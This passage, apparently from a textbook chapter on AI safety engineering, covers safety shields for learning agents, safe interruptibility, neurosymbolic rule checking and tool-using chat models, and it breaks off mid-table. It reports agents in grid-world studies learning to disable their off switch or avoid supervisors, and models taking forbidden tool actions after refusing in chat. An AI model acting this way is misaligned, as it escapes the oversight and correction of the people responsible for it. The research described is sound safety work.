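Ranking safety first doesn't help if the system's estimate of safety is wrong. A shield filters the learner's actions using a safety check that doesn't depend on anything the preference learner has estimated.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. A learner controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

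The engineer writes these rules as a specification, and a program converts it into an automaton. The automaton follows a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks a rule. The engineer also supplies a rough model of the environment, which lists what can happen but not how likely it is. In this model, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, none when it is closed, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out.

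The automaton and the model together define a game. At each step, an imaginary opponent picks any water level that the model allows, and the controller then opens or closes the valve. For the tank, the game has 602 states. An algorithm finds the winning region, which contains the states from which the controller can avoid an error forever, whatever the opponent does:

1. Start with every state that breaks no rule.
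2. Remove each state in which the opponent has a move that leaves the controller with no action that stays in the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield allows an action only if it keeps the tank in the winning region. At 94 litres, opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres and bring it to 100 if nothing flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the level gets low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it commits the tank to losing up to 3.

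The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or check each action the learner proposes. Checking proposed actions also works for a policy that has finished training.

### Why the guarantee covers any learner

The proof is by induction. The system starts in the winning region. Every state there has at least one action that keeps the system in the region whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only such actions. Every later state is therefore in the region too.

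This argument does not depend on how the learner chooses its actions, so the guarantee holds even if the learner is untrained, its reward model has a sign error, or its planner has found a greatly overrated route. A hybrid therefore has the same guarantee, whatever scores its preference learner gives. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, that action would make an accident possible no matter what the learner did afterwards.

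The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can flood the room. When Alshiekh and colleagues solve the game, they count any run that departs from the model as a win for the controller, so the proof doesn't cover what happens after the departure. A planner makes small errors in the model more dangerous, because a search for fast routes will often pick the route that passes as close to the laptop as the shield allows.

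The shield also has to know the current state. Misread sensors, mislabelled objects and late information can all make it fail. For example, an old camera image shows where the mug used to be. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle delayed observations and tests them in driving simulators.

Size is also a limit, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. Alshiekh and colleagues kept this manageable by modelling only what was relevant to safety, and computed shields for two small grid worlds in two seconds or less. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that does the computation while the robot is running. As the robot travels down a corridor, the program works out the risk of each option at the far end. This makes larger environments feasible,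 but the program looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can miss later dangers.

### What a shield can do to deference

A shield can break another component's guarantee by enforcing its own specification. Suppose the tank holds 2 litres and a person tells the controller to close the valve. A deferential learner passes the command on, but the shield blocks it because the tank might run dry. That may be the right outcome for a water tank, but a designer who wants people to have the final say has to route stop commands around the shield or build the shield so that it always treats stopping as safe.

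The shield can also replace an unsafe action with one the owner has forbidden, because the basic construction chooses an arbitrary safe action. Suppose the owner has told the mug robot not to stack the papers on the table. If the planner then proposes moving the mug over the laptop, the shield could replace this with stacking the papers, which breaks no rule in its specification. The robot would then stack the papers even though the learner deferred to the owner and the shield worked correctly.

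Alshiekh and colleagues describe a richer interface that makes this less likely. The learner sends a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield picks an action of its own. If the learner leaves refused actions off the list, the shield can choose one only when no listed action is safe. The designer could prevent this too by adding each refusal to the specification.

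The ranking can also help the learner. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues compared shields that received either one action or three ranked actions, with and without penalties for blocked actions. The learner found the best path only with three ranked actions and no penalties.

### Why no shield can enforce a risk limit perfectly

Where some risk is unavoidable, the designer can limit the probability of reaching a bad state instead of forbidding all risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that a shield then has to give up one of two properties that Alshiekh and colleagues' shield has:

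- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded version stays within the limit.
- **Permissiveness:** if a policy already stays within the limit, the shield never changes any of its actions.

Suppose the person is equally likely to sit on the left or the right of the table. On each side, the mug robot can take a careful route, on which it never spills, or a fast route, on which it always does. The chance of a spill must not exceed 50 per cent.

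| Route if the person is on the left | Route if the person is on the right | Chance of a spill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | Careful | 0% |
| Fast | Careful | 50% |
| Careful | Fast | 50% |
| Fast | Fast | 100% |

Only the policy that takes the fast route on both sides breaks the limit. But each trip reveals the robot's choice for only one side. If the person is on the left and the robot proposes the fast route, the shield has no way to check whether the robot would also have taken the fast route with the person on the right. Allowing the fast route on both sides lets the unsafe policy through, while blocking it on either side changes a policy that was within the limit.

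By the theorem, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield has both properties. For limits other than 50 per cent, the same example works with a chance event added before it. For a limit of 10 per cent, suppose the robot has an unavoidable spill on 5 per cent of trips, faces the choice above on 10 per cent, and is safe on the rest. If $p$ is the chance of a spill when it faces the choice, the total risk is $0.05 + 0.1p$, which is within the limit exactly when $p$ is at most 0.5.

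The shield lacks information about what the robot would have done in a situation that didn't arise, so a faster computer or a more accurate model wouldn't help. A different interface might help if it required the planner to submit its plans for both sides in advance and stick to them. The shield could then check the total risk and reject only the unsafe policy.

### Threshold shields

Many practical shields use a simpler test, which blocks an action if its risk is too far above that of the safest available action. Könighofer and colleagues use this test. Because the shield checks each action separately, the risks of the actions it allows can add up.

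Suppose the limit on risk for a whole trip is 20 per cent, and every route ends with an unavoidable 10 per cent risk. Before that, the robot can take two optional shortcuts, each with a 10 per cent risk of its own. It can take one shortcut and stay within the limit, with a total risk of $1 - 0.9^2 = 19$ per cent, but taking both would raise the total to $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1$ per cent.

A threshold shield compares the 19 per cent risk of taking the first shortcut with the 10 per cent risk of the safest alternative. If the robot gets through safely, the comparison at the second shortcut is the same, so the shield allows both shortcuts or neither. It could allow just one only if it kept a record of whether the robot had already taken the other.

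Choosing the threshold carefully can help in a particular environment but gives no general guarantee. For the version that limits the ratio between the two risks, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that for every threshold there is an environment where the shield lets the agent continue even after its choices have made it impossible to stay within the limit. When the safest action carries no risk, this version also blocks every risky action, as a shield with no risk allowance would, because any multiple of zero is zero.

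### Shields that keep a running total

The paper describes several alternatives that remember what the agent has done. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that didn't arise. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far,

$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

Here $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk from the state at step $k$, $Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk after the agent's choice $d_k$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching step $k$ by the path $h_k$. The shield intervenes when the sum would exceed the limit minus the lowest risk achievable from the start.

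In the shortcut example, that leaves an allowance of $0.20 - 0.10 = 0.10$. The first shortcut uses 0.09. The second would use $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 0.19. But the same shield fails in the two-sided example. The fast route uses 0.5 on each side, which is exactly the allowance, so the shield permits it on both and a spill is certain. An optimistic shield never changes a policy that is within the limit, but it doesn't always enforce the limit.

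A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in every situation that didn't arise. It blocks the first shortcut, then allows the second once the robot has behaved safely for a step. In the two-sided example, it blocks both fast routes. It always enforces the limit but interferes with many policies that were already safe.

Some safe shields allow more than the pessimistic one. A shield is saturated if it can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. For instance, a shield that allows the fast route on the left and never on the right is saturated. Such shields always exist, but the paper gives no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, its method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and moves step by step toward a saturated one. At each step, it takes a recorded situation and the action the agent proposed there, and calculates the risk of the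 worst policy the shield would allow if it permitted that action. If the risk is within the limit, the shield permits the action from then on. The designer can do this offline from a log, or online after each episode.

The online version must wait until the episode ends to update. If it updated immediately, it would allow the fast route on whichever side the person was sitting, and the first trip would end in a spill.

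The order of the updates also matters, because early permissions use up the risk allowance. A preference learner has the least information about its owner at the beginning, so an online shield could use up the allowance by permitting shortcuts that the owner turns out not to care about. Building the shield from the logs of a trained learner would avoid some of this waste.

The table gives test results for an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety. Each entry is the probability of reaching a bad state, followed in brackets by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The threshold shield here limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest possible risk.

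| Task and risk limit | No shield | Safest actions only | Threshold | Online | Offline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor with a pit, 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) | 10.0% (20%) |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 4.7% (84%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Small drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 16.0% (54%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Large drone delivery, 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 19.7% (73%) | 20.0% (74%) |

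The threshold shield often behaved either like the strictest shield or like no shield at all. On the large drone task, it stayed within the limit and allowed the most actions, but the designer would have had no guarantee of this beforehand. The online and offline shields stayed within the limit and usually allowed more actions than the other safe shields. They helped less with an agent that acted at random; on the small drone task, the offline shield allowed that agent 72 per cent of its actions, the same as the strictest shield. In these tests, the pessimistic shield was also overly strict, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the threshold shield.

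The new shields are fast enough for many robots, since even the slowest handled about 700 decisions per second. In most cases, after 40,000 steps of data, the offline shield allowed nearly as much as it ever would. However, the largest model had only 87,000 states. The guarantee also requires the designer to know every transition probability, whereas the strict shield for the water tank needed only a list of what could happen.

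### What an override teaches the learner

These guarantees cover the robot's actions. If the robot is still learning, an override also changes its training data, because the data now include actions the learner didn't choose.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) represent changes to the learner's actions by adding a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that the robot carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. It can describe the effect of a shield, a person with a stop button or a damaged motor, and it equals $\pi(a \mid s)$ when nothing overrides the learner.

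The effect on the learner depends on its update rule. Many methods keep a table of values $Q(s, a)$, each an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After the robot carries out $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the learner makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V - Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V$ is the value of what comes next. Three methods calculate $V$ differently:

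- **Q-learning** uses the best available next action, $V = \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses $V = Q(s', a')$, with $a'$ drawn from the learner's own policy.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses $V = Q(s', a')$, with $a'$ being the action that the robot actually carries out next, including any override.

Without overrides, the two versions of Sarsa are the same method. A fourth approach, direct reward maximisation, tries out whole policies and keeps the one with the highest total reward, without using these step-by-step values.

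An example from Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, shows the difference. A warehouse robot can sort boxes inside, which is worth 0.6, or fetch boxes from outside, which is worth 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in, which earns 0. Ignoring discounting and treating each job as a single choice, the methods give these results:

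| Method | Learned value of going outside | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 1 | Goes outside |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1 | Goes outside |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.5 | Stays inside |
| Direct reward maximisation | 0.5 | Stays inside |

With Q-learning, the value of going outside depends on the best thing the robot could do there, which is to fetch a box. The calculation ignores shutdowns, so the robot has no incentive to avoid the person. For the same reason, it goes outside and earns 0.5 on average, when staying in would earn 0.6. Empirical Sarsa earns the 0.6 by avoiding the place where people interrupt it.

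Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the correct values for a world without overrides, provided the robot keeps carrying out every action in every state. For virtual Sarsa, the policy must also settle on the actions with the highest values. Empirical Sarsa converges to values that account for the overrides, but only if the equations for those values have a solution, which they sometimes don't.

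They also tested the methods in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may freeze the agent on its way to the goal unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its movements are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa mostly left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and an evolutionary method, which maximises reward directly, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. (Individual runs of virtual Sarsa alternated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone, probably because the learning rate was fixed.) Each method either took overrides into account in both worlds or ignored them in both, so none got both tasks right.

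A designer can handle both drunkenness and supervisor interventions correctly by choosing which action to record. Suppose a drunk robot tries to walk straight ahead but stumbles left. If the designer records the executed action, "left", Q-learning ignores the stumble. If the designer records the chosen action, "straight ahead", Q-learning treats the stumble as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. So the designer should record the chosen action when the robot is drunk and the executed action when a supervisor intervenes. This works only if the override depends on the state and the agent's choice there, not on the rest of the agent's policy.

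### Should the learner allow for its shield?

The same choice arises with a shield that replaces actions. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss scoring a blocked proposal with either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. Both attach a consequence to the proposed action, so the learner learns about the shield as part of its world. A penalty tends to make the learner stop proposing unsafe actions. If the learner receives the replacement's reward instead, it may never stop, because proposing an unsafe action works as well as proposing the safe one. Neither method guarantees a safe policy without the shield, so the shield has to stay on after training.

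It usually helps if the learner adapts to a permanent shield. A mug robot that has learned it can't cross the keyboard will plan a good detour instead of heading for the laptop and relying on the shield to turn it away. But adapting to a person's stop command is dangerous, since the easiest way to adapt may be to avoid the person. A hybrid with both a shield and a stop button should therefore record the two kinds of override differently.

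Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning methods that normally converge still converge with a shield, if the learner can observe the shield's state and the rule for choosing replacement actions stays fixed. A shield that changes after every episode doesn't meet this condition until it stops changing.

### Safe interruptibility

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong formally defined a safely interruptible agent as one that, however people interrupt it during training, eventually learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa doesn't. A modified version called virtual Sarsa does have it. They also prove a somewhat weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but no real computer could run that agent.

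The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action everywhere, including in places where people always stop it. The agent therefore obeys a stop command only with probability $\theta$, which rises towards 1 during training. One suitable schedule is

$$\theta = 1 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of times the agent has been in that state and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, the agent still ignores one stop command in 100 after 10,000 visits. With $c = 0.01$, it ignores one in 10,000 at that point, but it also learns much more slowly about the actions that people prevent.

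If even one ignored command could be a disaster, $\theta$ has to be 1 from the start, so the theorem no longer applies. An action that the system always blocks never produces any data, so if the learner records only executed actions, its estimate of that action's value stays at the initial guess. If that guess is high, the mug robot keeps proposing to cross the keyboard for as long as it runs. The shield's guarantee still holds, but the one Orseau and Armstrong proved for the learner doesn't. This seems like the right trade-off for a robot near a laptop, though it means that the learner's proposals aren't good evidence of what it would do without the shield.

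The definition also doesn't suit every interruption. If someone switches the robot off at 2 a.m. every night for maintenance, the robot should put the mug down first, which requires it to expect the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that such cases may need a completely different solution.

They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. This gap is significant because PPO, which did poorly in the house-building game and which developers have widely used to train language models, is a policy-search method. The result also concerns how an agent learns values, not how it plans, so a planner that models when people press the button can still choose a route that avoids them, as Carey's faulty robot did.

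### Several learners at once

A group of agents can lack safe interruptibility even if each member has it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front of Bob's. Each car gets a reward for reaching its destination quickly and a penalty for following too closely.

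Adam often takes over from his car and brakes, which slows both his car and Bob's. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the small penalty for doing so is less than the loss from the delays. Later it snows and Adam needs to slow down. His brakes work and his own car never resisted him, but he can't slow down safely because Bob's car, which nobody had interrupted, is too close. Adam could also deliberately brake in a way that teaches Bob's car bad habits.

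Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't fit several learners because it refers to the best policy for a single agent. With several, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and the learners may never settle on fixed policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead propose a definition that applies to each step of learning. It requires the agents to keep trying every combination of actions in every state. It also requires that, given the agents' current values, the state and the action, the probability of each possible update does not depend on how often people interrupt.

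Whether a group meets this definition depends on what its agents can observe. A group of Q-learners inherits the property from its members if every agent sees what all the others did and learns a value for each combination of actions. If each agent sees only its own actions, the group does not meet the definition, even though a single Q-learner would.

In the proof, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Suppose agent B currently prefers 1, picks at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and has a supervisor who forces it to choose 1 with probability $\theta$. If agent A chooses 0, the chance of a match is

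$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1 - \theta).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this drops from 10 per cent without interruptions to 1 per cent with $\theta = 0.9$. Agent A sees its reward for choosing 0 fall but cannot tell that B's supervisor is the cause.

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by signaling every agent whenever any agent is interrupted, and having all of them discard that step. They prove that the remaining steps have the same statistics as steps in a world without interruptions. The proof assumes that interruptions don't depend on the result of the step. If an engineer instead discarded every step that ended in a crash, the agents would learn that crashes never happen.

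Even with the fix, interruptions can make the agents visit some states more often than others, and so influence which of several stable patterns they settle into. The theorems also assume that each agent stores its values in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions make common.

### Feedback from people when a shield is active

A shield can also mislead a preference learner by changing what the people who supply its training data do and see. Suppose an owner teaches the mug robot by steering it with a joystick while a shield prevents it from crossing the keyboard. The learner starts by assigning probability one half to each of two reward functions, "careful" and "hurried". The robot then takes the detour three times. Because the shield had ruled out the shortcut, both reward functions predict the detour with certainty, and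 the probabilities should stay at 50 per cent. If the learner instead treats the detours as free choices over the shortcut, it becomes 99 per cent confident that the owner is careful.

The learner can avoid this mistake if the interface reports which actions the shield allowed. If the owner pushed the joystick towards the keyboard and the shield overruled it, the interface should report that too, because the push is evidence that the owner was in a hurry, while the route the robot took suggests the opposite.

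Comparisons between recorded routes have a different weakness. If every recording comes from a shielded robot, none shows a route over the keyboard, so the reward model's scores for such routes are guesses. This does no harm while the shield blocks those routes. But if someone loosens the shield, the planner can choose routes unlike any the reward model was trained on, which is where over-optimisation is most likely. The designer should therefore collect new comparisons before loosening the shield, using a simulator if the routes are dangerous.

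A shield can also hide the learner's mistakes from the people who could correct them. An owner who sees the robot take a sensible detour every day has no reason to object, even if the learner proposes the shortcut every time. Showing the owner the blocked proposals would let them correct the learner while the shield is still preventing accidents.

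## Translating between learned and rule-based parts

A shield for a hot-water tank can read the water level from a gauge, but rules for robots and assistants often use terms that no gauge measures, such as "person in the path" or "the user consented". A learned component decides whether each of these terms, which engineers call symbols, applies, and the rule module treats its output as true. Even a rule that would prevent every accident fails if the learned component gets the symbol wrong.

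### One rule, from words to action

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, use a driving rule that goes through four stages:

1. The rule in words is "Yield to pedestrian".
2. The formal rule is $\mathbf{G}(\textit{pedestrian} \to \mathbf{X}\,\lnot\,\textit{publish velocity})$. Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". Whenever there is a pedestrian, the car must not send a movement command at the next step.
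3. A function called `pedestrian_observed()` returns true or false. On a real car, a learned classifier has to work this out from camera images.
4. If the function returns true, the driving program calls `stop()`.

A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a plan, can prove that the driving program obeys the formula. But the proof doesn't show that the classifier's answer is correct or that the formula means the same as the words.

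In this case it doesn't quite. A driver yields to someone who is crossing and drives past someone on the pavement. The formula treats both alike, so a car that obeyed it on a busy street would hardly move. (The paper also prints the formula without the brackets. By the usual convention, the rule would then apply only if a pedestrian were present at every moment, so it would almost never make the car stop.)

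### What a 1 per cent error does to the guarantee

Suppose the formula is right and the car always stops when the classifier reports a pedestrian, but the classifier misses 1 per cent of pedestrians. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one miss in 100 encounters is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

To bring this down to 1 per cent, the classifier could miss only about one pedestrian in 10,000.

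Errors often have a shared cause, such as fog. Suppose the car meets 100 pedestrians a day, and the classifier misses all of them on one day in 100 and none on the other days. The average is still one miss per day. The probability of at least one miss on a given day is 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the errors were independent, but a bad day has 100 misses.

Correlated errors do more harm when a system relies on repeated looks. Suppose the car has a 1 per cent chance of missing a person on each look, gets five looks at the same person, and needs only one detection. If the errors are independent, it will miss all five times in one case out of 10 billion. If the errors come from the person's dark clothing, which looks the same in every image, the chance of missing all five times stays at 1 in 100. Engineers who test the classifier on unrelated photographs will measure the 1 per cent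 error rate but won't learn how the errors cluster.

### Passing on the confidence

A learned component can pass on its confidence with each symbol. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) proposes this for a factory robot that fastens screws. In its example, a vision model identifies a screw's thread as M3 with confidence 0.70 and the tool as a Phillips screwdriver with confidence 0.82. If these numbers are accurate and the errors are independent, both identifications are right only 57 per cent of the time. A planner that received only the symbols could prove its plan correct while relying on a false premise. If it also received the confidences, it could look again before acting.

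The robot's torque limit is more secure. The planner looks it up using the hole's thread size and material, which come from the design files, so a vision error can't change it. The paper presents this as a design and gives no measurements.

Confidence also matters because the two kinds of mistake are not equally bad. If the penalty is 1 point for a needless stop and 10,000 points for hitting someone, the car should stop whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above about 1 in 10,000. A classifier that outputs "no pedestrian" for any probability below 50 per cent discards the information needed for that decision, much as a point estimate discards a preference learner's uncertainty.

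### Checking plans against rules in plain words

Writing formulas takes expertise, so Yang and colleagues built a system that checks plans against rules in ordinary language. Given a plan and a rule, a language model outputs a verdict on whether the plan complies, along with an explanation. For training, they used 400 plans and 15 rules that also had formal versions, so a model checker could supply the right answers. A small neural network then learned to predict whether the verdict was correct from the plan and the explanation. When the network predicts a mistake, the system reverses the verdict.

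(The paper calls a plan "safe" if the language model and the model checker agree about it. A plan that runs pedestrians over therefore counts as safe if the language model correctly judges that it breaks the rule.)

The system's verdicts were at least 95 per cent accurate for a simulated car and a wheeled robot doing the same tasks, and about 90 per cent accurate for a legged robot and a drone, which had different rules. Each test checked 40 plans against 5 rules, so 95 per cent accuracy means 10 wrong verdicts out of 200.

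Each verdict comes with a probability of being correct, which the paper calls a guarantee. This probability is estimated from 400 calibration examples and assumes that new cases come from the same distribution. In the main worked example, the language model wrongly classified a plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians", and the system gave a 97.1 per cent probability that this was a mistake. But that rule paraphrases one from training, and the model checker confirmed the result with the old formula, so the example is weak evidence about rules with new content.

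Yang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train the planner. The share of its plans that followed the rules was 10 to 20 per cent higher than with other training methods. They measured this share with a model checker and handwritten formulas, so the planner hadn't merely learned to exploit the small network's mistakes.

### Turning written policies into logic

Amazon Web Services offers a tool that translates a company's policy into logical rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Three language models separately translate each answer into premises and a conclusion. A solver then tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy. The tool approves the answer only if the conclusion follows and all three translations agree.

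A solver can find combinations that language models overlook. In one example, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season. A chatbot answers no, and two language models judge that answer correct. But the policy lets visitors buy credits at a discount, and the solver finds a way to get in for $35.34.

An and colleagues tested the tool on 563 answers about policy documents, with three attempts at each. Nobody had corrected the translated policies beforehand. The last row of the table gives results for three language models that judged the answers without using formal logic.

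| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Soundness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three translations that must agree | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) | 99.4% |
| One translation | 27 of 558 (4.8%) | 317 of 1,131 (28.0%) | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 30 of 558 (5.4%) | 366 of 1,131 (32.4%) | 98.2% |

Soundness here means the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, so a tool that rejected everything would score 100 per cent. A user who sees an approved answer would care more about how often approved answers are wrong. In this test, 10 of the 179 approved answers were wrong, or about 1 in 18. An and colleagues accept the low approval rate because a chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the question to a person.

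If the translations had failed independently, requiring three to agree would have cut the rate of wrong approvals from 4.8 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. The measured rate was roughly 160 times that. All three translations relied on the same unchecked version of the policy, so any mistake in it affected them all. The language models may also misread the same sentences.

Other studies report higher accuracy on easier material. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates sentences into temporal logic and compares the formulas from several generators. The system reached 96.4 and 100 per cent accuracy on two strictly filtered test sets. However, the researchers had removed 48 per cent of the original benchmark data because it was ambiguous or inconsistent, and real policies aren't filtered this way. For driving law, the main limitation was vocabulary, because the system often had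 no symbol for a term in the law.

A translation can also be accurate but leave out most of a policy. Hong and colleagues wrote a policy of 88 rules for an AI agent that works with medical records, and hand-coded checks for 23 of them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model translate the same policy into a formal language for access rules. They report in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that the translation covered substantially more of the policy than the hand-coded checks did. They work at Sondera, the company that released the enforcement software.

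Mondl and colleagues then replayed recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks. The translated rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. The hand-coded checks were already in place in 86 of the 259 runs, and the translated rules still blocked 85 of those, which Mondl and colleagues count as violations of the rest of the policy. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before making any change. An agent in a recording can't respond to a block by asking for confirmation, so the test doesn't measure how much useful work a live agent could still do. That matters for safety too, because they warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

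### Wrong translations and incomplete rules

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two criteria for translating text into formal rules. Coverage means that every relevant requirement in the text has a rule. Faithfulness means that the text justifies every rule. To test faithfulness, a language model describes each rule in words without seeing the original text, and the system compares that description with the original. Both criteria concern only how well the rules match the text, so a translation can meet them perfectly and still lack a rule that was mistakenly left out of the text.

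An and colleagues found both kinds of problem in an airline's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. It later lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions, so the tool rejected a correct answer about a passenger who had been refused boarding. Anyone who read the whole policy could have fixed this translation error.

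Under the same policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of at least five hours. It's unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and then took the flight. The airline has to decide what it meant, so a better translator can't settle the question.

Until it does, a system can handle the clear cases. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) describes a search for formulas that are stricter and looser than the intended reading of an ambiguous sentence. In the airline's case, the strict reading would give refunds only to delayed passengers who didn't take the flight, and the loose one to all delayed passengers. Someone who waited six hours and went home qualifies under both. Only delayed passengers who took the flight need a human decision, because the two readings disagree about them.

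People improved the refund rules, though it took several hours of work. Wrong approvals fell from 2 of 18 to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. With only 18 cases, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15 per cent. Also, only about a third of the test questions were new to the people who revised the rules.

Human checking can be unreliable. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), people reviewed changes to access rules. Their accuracy on the hardest task was 39 per cent, and it rose to 93 per cent with a tool that computes which requests a policy allows and summarises them in readable form.

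A preference learner can fill some gaps in the rules, as with the passport that no rule covered, but the proof about the rule module doesn't apply to what the learner has learned. Even *LeanGuard* (2026), which proves that its procedure for admitting an agent's actions is correct, has guarantees that hold only relative to the formal policy and trusted inputs.

### Chat-trained models with tools

Developers train chat assistants on human preferences, partly to make them refuse harmful requests, and measure the result mostly in conversation. To turn such a model into an agent, they add a harness, the term *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses for software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. The refusal rate in chat is then a guarantee about one component, the model, and may or may not hold for the whole agent.

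In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with five openly available models. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each model a chat version of each and a version with tools for actions such as wiring money or changing a grade. Fixed programs checked the tool calls for 20 kinds of forbidden action, such as a transfer without the required approval.

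| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe action with tools | Unsafe action, among requests refused in chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The last column measures how often a refusal failed to carry over. Command R has the lowest figure mainly because it rarely used its tools. It called a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

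The chat and tool versions had the same intent, but the tool versions named particular tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording. The checks raised false alarms on 1.4 to 3.4 per cent of harmless requests, too few to explain the results.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal training is the wrong method for agents. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it, and the paper argues that the text the model sees doesn't show this. It concludes that developers should enforce permissions outside the model.

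That argument seems too strong as a general claim, because developers can describe the permissions in the prompt. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, replacing a neutral prompt with one containing explicit safety reminders reduced the figure in the last column from 25 to 3 per cent for Gemma and from 37 to 11 per cent for Llama. But it was still 39 per cent for Qwen with the reminders, so relying on them alone would be risky.

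The models in that study had tools but no planner or memory. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested more elaborate arrangements, with six leading models and 60,112 scored answers. The questions measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and whether the model refused the right requests. Each model answered directly and in three other ways:

- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search and a notepad.
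- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

The table gives the share of safe answers when each model responded directly, and the change in percentage points with each arrangement.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
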